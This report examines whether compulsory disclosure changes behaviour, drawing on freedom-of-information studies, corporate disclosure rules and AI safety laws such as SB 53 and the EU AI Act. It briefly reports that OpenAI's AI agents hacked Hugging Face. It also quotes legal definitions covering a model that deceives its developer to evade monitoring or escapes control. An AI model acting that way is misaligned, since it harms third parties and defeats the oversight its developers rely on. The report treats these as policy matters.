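Fisman and colleagues measured how well American public bodies comply with freedom-of-information laws, using requests sent through the website MuckRock. Its users often send the same request to many agencies at once, so the researchers could compare how different agencies answered the same question from the same person. They had 21,754 such requests with a clear outcome.

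Agencies rejected more requests in states where more officials had been convicted of corruption. But the strictness of a state's written law was essentially unrelated to how often its agencies rejected identical requests.

In the most corrupt states, agencies were 11 percentage points more likely before an election to reject a request or delay it until after the vote, compared with an overall failure rate of 37%. There was no such rise in other states. In January 2015, journalists asked Chicago's police for dashcam footage of an officer killing the teenager Laquan McDonald. The city released it that November, after a court case and long after the mayor's re-election campaign. Emails later showed that the mayor's office had helped withhold the material.

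These findings seem to conflict with those of Cordis and Warren, because it is hard to see how strict laws would double convictions if they do not make agencies release more records. The two studies may be compatible, though, because they cover mostly different periods, and a bulk request on MuckRock may not resemble a local reporter's request about a suspicious contract. *Dark deserts* (Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) found that states with fewer newspapers for their size comply less well with public-records laws. Perhaps strong laws work mainly where there are reporters to use them.

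The right to appeal against a refusal also seems to matter. Fisman and colleagues cite a study of development projects which found better results after the donor agency adopted an access-to-information policy, but only where people could appeal. In ProMarket's *State corruption influences government transparency during elections* (2026), Fisman and his co-authors suggest preventing politicians from influencing the staff who handle requests, though they admit this is difficult when those staff work for the agency under scrutiny.

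### The chilling effect

If officials never create a record, they don't have to refuse a request for it. A chilling effect is when people write less down, or speak less frankly, because the record may become public. Whether freedom-of-information laws have this effect is disputed.

Britain's law came into force in 2005. Ben Worthy and his colleagues studied its effects on central government, local government and Parliament, partly by interviewing officials. Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial*, report that they looked hard for a chilling effect and found none. They agree that government records have become worse, but blame this on the disorder of email and mobile phones.

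Officials told the researchers that a missing record would get them into more trouble than an embarrassing one. In testimony to Canadian MPs, published by openparliament.ca, Worthy said the law had if anything slightly improved central government's records, because officials wrote more professional emails. He had found a few isolated cases of people recording less in local government. He said most officials did not have time to think about information requests while writing.

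Senior figures in British government have given a different account. Tony Blair, whose government passed the law, said it made people cautious about recording frank discussions. David Cameron complained that it was clogging up government, and Liz Truss that it made meetings impossible. Gus O'Donnell, formerly Britain's most senior civil servant, suggested that officials were keeping plans for Brexit in their heads. All four knew how government worked, but they also had reason to dislike a law that exposed them to criticism. Officials also had reason not to admit to a researcher that they had broken record-keeping rules.

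In *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, Worthy (2025) still sees no sign of a chilling effect among officials, and notes that public bodies have not made more use of the exemptions that protect policy advice. But Worthy has become more worried about politicians. An inquiry into a Northern Irish energy scheme found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate requests. During the pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting the messages because a request could capture them.

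In 2022, Britain's information commissioner found that ministers and staff at the health department had used private channels extensively, but without intending to avoid information requests. Such messages may still be out of reach when somebody asks for them. In the United States, the campaign group American Oversight opened an investigation in August 2026 into allegations, so far unproven, of document destruction and use of the messaging app Signal at the Interior Department.

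Archivists at Canada's National Archives tried to answer the question by comparing government records from before and after the country's access law took effect in 1983. *In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, reports that the archivists expected to find damage. They examined the quantity of records in seven areas of government, how much of the government's work the records covered, whether they formed a coherent account and how well each institution managed them.

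In the one flagrant case the archivists found, the Canadian Blood Committee, which dealt with the country's blood supply, decided in 1989 to destroy the tapes and transcripts of its meetings so that nobody could request them. But records seemed to have improved at central agencies such as the Treasury Board, because those agencies needed detailed files to do their own work. A government task force, relying partly on the archivists' study, concluded that there was no evidence that the law had affected how officials created or managed records.

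Evidence from both countries suggests that ordinary officials mostly continued to keep records, while some politicians and committees deliberately avoided creating records or destroyed them. Nobody knows how common such avoidance and destruction are.

### Why missing records are hard to count

A note that nobody wrote leaves no trace, unlike a destroyed record, which may leave behind a minute of the decision to destroy it or a copy on someone else's phone. If a department replies that it has no record of a meeting, the official may have been hiding something or may have thought the meeting unimportant. Page counts are also a poor guide to candour, because a file can grow thicker while its contents become less frank.

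The Canadian archivists could see only records that had reached the archives, which keep a small share of what government produces. They chose programmes whose work had changed little and which made little use of new technology. This made the comparison fairer but excluded the programmes where informal messages were most likely to replace written files. Email and WhatsApp would have changed record-keeping even without an access law, so a simple comparison of old and new files cannot isolate the law's effect.

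The proven cases are also a biased sample. The Covid inquiry could read Gething's message about deletion because a copy survived. People who deleted messages more thoroughly, or made decisions in unrecorded conversations, would not appear in the evidence.

### The incentive not to find out

Officials may also avoid gathering information. Argenziano and Weeds (2018), in *Bias and Negligence with Freedom of Information*, use a mathematical model to show how a disclosure law could cause this. In the model, officials cannot hide or distort information they have, so any harm comes from information they never collect.

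In the model, an official chooses between two actions, which could be approving or rejecting a project. A number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, measures how good the project is. Approving it costs society 1 − θ and rejecting it costs θ, so approval is the right decision when θ is above 0.5. The official cares about society but also receives a private benefit b from approving. An official who knows θ will therefore approve when

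θ ≥ (1 − b) / 2

If b is 0.4, the official approves any project with θ above 0.3, including those between 0.3 and 0.5 that society would be better off without. Argenziano and Weeds call this bias, and they call an official's failure to find out θ negligence. An official who does not know θ approves every project and is wrong half the time.

Research takes money and effort. Without a disclosure law, the information is worth (1 − b)² / 4 to the official, or 0.09 in this example, but it would be worth 0.25 to society if officials used it properly. Officials therefore do too little research even when no one can inspect their files.

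A freedom-of-information law allows a monitor, such as a journalist, to investigate. If the file shows bias, the official suffers a penalty p. If the file shows that the official never obtained the information, the penalty is only a fraction z of p. In the full model, the monitor weighs the cost of investigating against the chance of finding something. A simpler version, in which the monitor investigates every approval, is enough to show the problem. The official's threshold for approval rises to (1 − b + p) / 2, and the information is now worth

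(1 − b + p)² / 4 − p/2 + zp

Suppose that p is 0.2 and that a study to establish θ would cost the official 0.08.

| Situation | Value of the study to the official | Does the official commission it? | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure law | 0.09 | Yes | 20% |
| Disclosure law, no penalty for negligence | 0.06 | No | 50% |
| Disclosure law, penalty for negligence half that for bias | 0.16 | Yes | 10% |

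If negligence carries no penalty, the disclosure law makes decisions worse. A study might show that the project is bad, and the official would then have to give it up or risk punishment, so it is safer to approve the project without a study. If the penalty for negligence is large enough (in this example, more than 15% of the penalty for bias), the law makes the official more willing to commission the study.

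Argenziano and Weeds find that making investigations cheaper can increase negligence without reducing bias. Rewarding the monitor more for exposing negligence can have the same effect when the official's penalty is small. But raising that penalty towards its ideal level always reduces negligence.

Argenziano and Weeds's model might help explain the British evidence. Officials who fear a missing record more than an embarrassing one face a high penalty for negligence, so the law gives them little reason to avoid information. A minister may face a much lower penalty. This is conjecture, since Argenziano and Weeds did not test the model on real officials.

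### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

An accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let researchers compare what policymakers said before and after they came to expect publication. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to do the same with future ones.

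Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested a version of this fear in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, using a record of whether each member had voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. This record is more informative than the votes because members often objected in discussion and then voted with him. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement.

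Hansen, McMahon and Prat looked for benefits as well as costs in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). Members who wanted to appear competent to future readers might prepare better, but they might also avoid standing out. The researchers studied 19 members from four years before the change to four years after it. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about.

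On average, members used 53% more numbers when discussing the economy and asked 29% fewer questions when discussing what to do about interest rates. But the economy was changing too, and after 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Publication should affect newcomers more because their reputations are less established.

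The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Members prepare their remarks on the economy in advance, while the policy discussion is more spontaneous.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No significant change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No significant change | −52% |
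| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made them prepare more and conform more.

To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how far a member's topics reappeared in what colleagues said later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the measure of similarity. The researchers take this as a sign that better preparation outweighed conformity. However, a newcomer who had become good at guessing what Greenspan would talk about next would also score as influential. The measure also does not show whether the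 committee set better interest rates.

The findings on preparation and conformity also have weaknesses. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant occurred. They found almost no significant effects, as they had hoped. But in one version of this test, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 38% relative to veterans', not far short of the 48% after the real change. The 38% could be due to chance, but it weakens the evidence of better preparation. As for conformity, newcomers did not differ significantly from veterans on Meade and Stasavage's simpler measure of dissent.

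Some of the disagreement may have moved outside the meeting, where Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle potentially embarrassing disputes. Federal Reserve governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the chairman used to visit governors individually before meetings. But their main results became stronger when they left the governors out, so these private talks do not explain the results.

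### Would AI company staff still write down their doubts?

None of these studies examined AI companies. They covered officials and central bankers, whose circumstances are different, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether disclosure laws make AI companies' staff less willing to write down safety doubts.

Freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover private companies, and SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks but not employees' emails. Those emails could still come out in a lawsuit or investigation. Argenziano and Weeds apply their model to court proceedings and the approval of new products, where a company might avoid research that could later be used against it. An AI developer could decline to run a test if a bad result would be more damaging than no result. A law that punished companies for hiding test results but not for failing to test would encourage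 this.

British officials kept writing things down partly because their professional codes required it. An engineer at an AI company may have no such code and may worry more about a court reading a message than about failing to keep a record. The Federal Reserve evidence suggests that disclosure could make such engineers prepare their arguments more carefully but challenge their superiors less, especially if they are new. Central bankers reacted this way even though publication was delayed by five years.

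Freedom-of-information laws already cover some public bodies that use AI. Worthy mentions a British request that revealed the policy advice a minister had been getting from ChatGPT. Using a chatbot leaves a written record of questions that a minister might once have asked an adviser aloud, though ministers may learn to avoid leaving one.

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a published safety document, but they cannot see whether internal messages have become less frank. A developer could give independent researchers access to messages from before and after a disclosure law took effect. The researchers could count how often staff raised doubts about a model and, as in research on the Federal Reserve, compare newcomers with veterans. They would still miss doubts that staff had begun to raise only in person.

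## Compulsory publication by companies in other industries

Freedom-of-information laws mostly don't cover private companies, but other laws require companies to publish facts about their own conduct. Economists have studied several American examples closely. These companies are a better guide to how AI developers behave than police officers or civil servants are because, like AI developers, they have investors and a reputation to protect, and often gather the published facts themselves.

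### Water utilities and their customers

American water utilities must give their customers a yearly report on their water, including any violation of federal standards. Congress imposed the duty in 1996, and the first reports covered 1998. Utilities with up to 500 customers need only supply the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more must mail it. Those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

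These thresholds let researchers compare utilities with different duties. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail the report cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the work to 46,900 utilities across the country. It matched each utility above the 500-customer line with a smaller one that had the same type of ownership and water source and a similar record of violations. The duty to publish reduced health violations by 33%, or about 0.04 per utility a year from an average of 0.12. The effect lasted for all four observable years. Mailing the report or posting it online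 made no consistent further difference.

As a check, Baker and colleagues tested a false start date for the rule in each year from 1994 to 1997 and found no effect, which suggests that the two groups were not already diverging. But when they excluded the 4,147 utilities with more than 10,000 customers and controlled more flexibly for size, they could no longer detect an effect of the real rule. This is a serious weakness, because if the duty to publish caused the improvement, the improvement should also appear among utilities fairly close to the 500-customer line.

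It is also unclear why a utility would respond. Its customers have no other supplier, and even if they all drank bottled water instead, it would lose only about 3% of its household sales. Political pressure is a possible reason, but the effect did not vary consistently with customers' income, race, education or voting. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that preparing the report led operators to run their systems better, though they have no data on what operators changed.

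Operators had been reporting the violations to the regulator for years, so they cannot have learned of them from the report. They may have learned how to prevent violations, or they may have disliked having to tell the people they served. The second explanation would be an effect of self-awareness or reputation, and it would not depend on customers' politics either.

### Pressure from investors, workers and neighbours

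A US rule for mine owners makes it possible to test whether it matters who sees the information. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public elsewhere, so the rule mainly made them easier for investors to see.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. The study covered 151 registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The registered owners' mines received about 11% fewer safety citations per hour of inspection than other mines and had 13% fewer injuries. Government inspectors write the citations, so a company cannot lower the number just by changing its own reports. Productivity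 also seems to have fallen, which suggests that the owners traded some of it for safety. But other changes after 2010 may have affected registered owners differently from others.

Investors seem to have noticed these disclosures. An early draft of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reports that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% when it disclosed an imminent-danger order, which inspectors issue for hazards that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Part of the fall may be due to the order itself, which can interrupt production, rather than to its disclosure in a financial report.

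The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety law in much of the United States, publicises violations itself. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A few regions already had such a cutoff. In April 2009 one of them issued a release about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that faced penalties of $73,275, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

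OSHA did not announce the cutoffs, so employers could not bargain for a penalty just below them. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, which involved similar violations but which OSHA did not seek to publicise. A press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and Johnson explains in an appendix that a press release might change which workplaces it inspects. But nearby workplaces also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, so the improvement was probably real.

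Johnson (2020) calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The paper's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the assumptions. An inspection mainly affects the workplace inspected, where it cuts later violations by 48%, according to research cited in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). A press release can reach every similar employer in the area, which matters because OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. But press releases cannot replace inspections, because they publicise what inspections find.

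Employers improved only in areas with strong unions, even if their own workers were not unionized. Johnson argues that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, but only if they have enough bargaining power. This is less certain than the main result because places with strong unions also differ in many other ways. But it fits the earlier finding that labels on hazardous substances do little for workers who cannot easily change their jobs or conditions.

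Neighbours can also put pressure on companies, as they did with fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock. From about 2010, many American states made companies disclose where each new well was, who operated it and which chemicals they used. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied 154,324 wells in 16 states. They compared surface water in areas with fracking to surface water in nearby areas without it, before and after each state's rule. They tracked the concentration of four salts common in fracking wastewater, using readings that did not come from the operators.

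Salt concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after the rules took effect, or by 9% to 17% in another version of the paper, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023). The fall was statistically significant for three of the four salts. Concentrations usually spike three to six months after drilling begins, when a well brings up large amounts of wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22%. Spills and leaks also became less likely. Companies drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from cleaner operations. Concentrations did not fall significantly in areas that had only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover.

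Local news coverage, protests and volunteering for anti-fracking groups all increased soon after the rules came in. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and where publicly traded companies owned a larger share of the wells. Bonetti and colleagues conclude that disclosure worked by enabling public pressure. Counties with newspapers may differ from those without in other ways, but the timing of the protests supports their conclusion.

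The rules focused on wells and chemicals, but the improvement was in wastewater handling. People who know which company is drilling nearby can also ask about its other practices, so a disclosure rule may affect conduct it does not mention.

### When companies measure their own pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is one of the best-known American disclosure schemes, but its effects are hard to establish. Under a 1986 law, industrial plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of certain chemicals they release, and the agency publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by 21% between 2014 and 2023, and reported air releases by 32%, according to the EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

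These figures do not show that publication caused the fall. The inventory has no data from before plants had to report, and other pollution rules and changes in industry affected the same plants. Pollution may also have fallen by less than the plants reported.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. Plants sometimes reported large drops in emissions when the monitors showed no similar drop. This alone does not prove that the reports were wrong, since monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, and wind can carry a plant's emissions away from a monitor.

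Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test, using a regularity known as Benford's law. In many large sets of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is about

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

By this formula, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Numbers that people guess or invent often fail to follow the pattern. If first digits become steadily rarer from 1 to 9 in the monitor readings, they should also do so in the plants' reports. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern. Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The plants were not necessarily dishonest, because rough guesses could also fail the test.

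The accuracy of such reports can improve. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) also used Benford's law in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that lead data had become more accurate. But published mistakes can remain uncorrected for a long time. ProPublica found that an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland was not real. The alarming figures had been on the EPA's public website but had caused no outcry.

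The EPA checks the reports for errors, contacts plants about suspicious figures and can take enforcement action, according to its *TRI Data Quality*. These checks will catch some mistakes, but a plausible false figure could pass unless someone also measures the pollution.

### Restaurant grades and the missing health benefit

For years, the leading example of successful disclosure was restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that grading, which began in January 1998, had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Nearly 30 other places, including New York City and South Korea, have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited the health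 result in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

Ho and colleagues collected hospital records going back to 1983 and found another explanation. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and mostly did not reach northern California. As it faded, illness fell faster in Los Angeles than in the state as a whole, and the last part of that decline coincided with the new grades.

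Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, had much the same experience.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

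In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced grades that year, and found much the same apparent effect. They also objected to the original model's assumption that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

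In a reply with the same main title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, but suggested the grades might have improved hygiene there too.

Hygiene grades for Los Angeles restaurants are unlikely to have caused the fall in foodborne illness, for two reasons given in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019). The fall began in 1994, four years before the grades. The supposed effect also appeared at full strength across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could not yet have graded most of Los Angeles's more than 20,000 restaurants. Grading may still have made kitchens cleaner, because Jin and Leslie also found that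 inspection scores rose and that diners responded to the grades, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine those findings.

The first randomized trial of restaurant grading gives little reason to expect a large health benefit. In 2017, King County, which includes Seattle, began giving each restaurant one of four ratings based on its last four inspections. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, divided the county into four regions, randomly chose the order in which the regions received ratings, and used those still waiting as the control group. They found no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling. All the regions had ratings by the end of the year, so the trial could have missed a slow improvement.

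A separate team observed restaurants without rating them. Its findings suggested that the official inspectors may have become less willing to cite the same practices as serious violations. If so, anyone who relied on the official scores would have wrongly concluded that hygiene had improved.

### The conditions that recur

Four features recur in the cases where companies' conduct seems to have improved: the rule requires a standard measure, readers can compare the result with a legal limit or with other companies, someone who sees the information can hurt the company, and someone other than the company checks the facts.

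| Rule | Standard measure and comparison | Who could hurt the company | Independent check | Did conduct improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water reports | Violations of federal standards | Customers, but only weakly | Partial | Probably |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and orders | Investors | Government inspectors | Probably |
| Workplace press releases | Violations and penalties | Workers in strongly unionised areas | Government inspectors | Yes, at nearby workplaces |
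| Fracking disclosure | The same basic facts for each well | Neighbours, campaigners and the press | Water readings from other sources | Probably |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Quantity of each chemical | Neighbours, campaigners and the press | Weak | Uncertain |
| Restaurant grades | A letter or rating | Diners | Government inspectors | No good evidence of less illness |

The four conditions help predict whether compulsory publication works, but not reliably. Water utilities seem to have improved even though their customers could do little in response. Restaurant grades satisfy all four conditions, yet researchers have not shown that they prevent illness. This may be because the grades measure the wrong thing. An inspector who visits once or twice a year sees only a small part of what happens in a kitchen, and cannot see salmonella inside an egg. For publication to work, the published measure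 also has to track the harm the law is meant to prevent.

### Which conditions AI disclosure meets

AI disclosure has no standard measure of safety. Because developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, two companies can use different tests and different definitions of an unacceptable risk. A reader who compares their frameworks may be unable to tell which company is more careful. Water reports don't have this problem because every utility has to meet the same federal standards.

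Customers, skilled staff and investors could all hurt a frontier developer by leaving. A business can usually change its AI supplier more easily than a household can change its water company. If investors in a developer worth $500 billion reacted as mining companies' investors did to imminent-danger orders, its market value would fall by about $2 billion, nearly 2,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But an imminent-danger order is a clear sign that something is wrong, which a safety framework written by the company itself will rarely be.

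Independent checks are only beginning. The Illinois audits test a company only against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. California has no AI equivalent of OSHA's programme, in which inspectors find violations and the agency then names the company.

Under the fracking rules, knowing the location and operator of each well helped people who were already worried direct their questions to the right company. This suggests a fairly cheap improvement for AI, which is a public list of which deployers use which systems, and for what decisions. The list would be most useful to people affected by those decisions, such as job applicants and benefit claimants. It would do less about catastrophic risks from frontier models, because there is no obvious local community to organise against them.

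## What AI developers did once publication became compulsory

When SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the leading American developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledged this but found that some companies' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. The law could therefore do little to make the leading companies start publishing, but it could still change what they published and whether they kept to it.

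### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year count as large frontier developers and have extra duties.

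| Duty | Who has it | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | How the company approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside testing, security and the risks of using its models internally | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | By the day they release a new or substantially modified model |
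| Incident report | All frontier developers | What happened, when, and why it qualifies | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |

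The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition doesn't cover a model that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

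Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

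Each company writes its own framework, which must describe how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The company therefore helps define when it must publish one. Companies may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This helps explain why the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face did not qualify.

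Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, but the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised annual summary of incidents. The first is due by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
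| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits start 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The public | The regulator; the public sees a summary if necessary |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
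| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit | The regulator can evaluate models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's original law was stricter. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual audits, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped the prohibition and the audits and reduced the fines. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to California's law. One important difference is that New York's regulator can write further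 rules, including additional publication requirements.

Illinois has restored the audits. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result and requires them to publish the report within 30 days. But developers decide what to redact before publication, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

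The EU relies less on the public. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

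Signatories to the code published by the European Commission (2025) must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. They must also describe a model's architecture to the regulator on request. But they need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Partnership on AI complains in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour such private disclosure.

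The Commission can act on private reports. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $10 billion in turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the code or complied another way. Private reporting had not worked well in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) quotes the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complaining that the EU had learned of the hack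 from a company blog post.

### Who had already published a framework

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models and report publicly on what the models could do, but they did not promise to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

| Developer | First published framework | Circumstances |
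|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Own initiative |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Own initiative |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Days before the Seoul summit |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | February 2025 | The Seoul deadline |
| xAI | August 2025 | Published only a draft by the Seoul deadline |

None of these seven companies published its first framework under SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. A total of twelve companies had published a framework by the end of that year. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among them, and it is unclear whether SB 53 applies to foreign companies. The act does not expressly limit where it applies, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state.

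It is harder to tell whether the EU rules led any company to write its first framework. A signatory can send its framework to the AI Office without publishing the full text, so a company could have written one for the regulator without the public knowing.

Transparency reports had more room for improvement. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one in August. SB 53 would have required both reports on release day if the models exceeded its computing threshold. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how many reports have been on time since January 2026. Such a count would be one of the easier ways to test the law, because release and publication dates are both public.

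### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy it had first adopted in 2023 as a separate document. The company said the new framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

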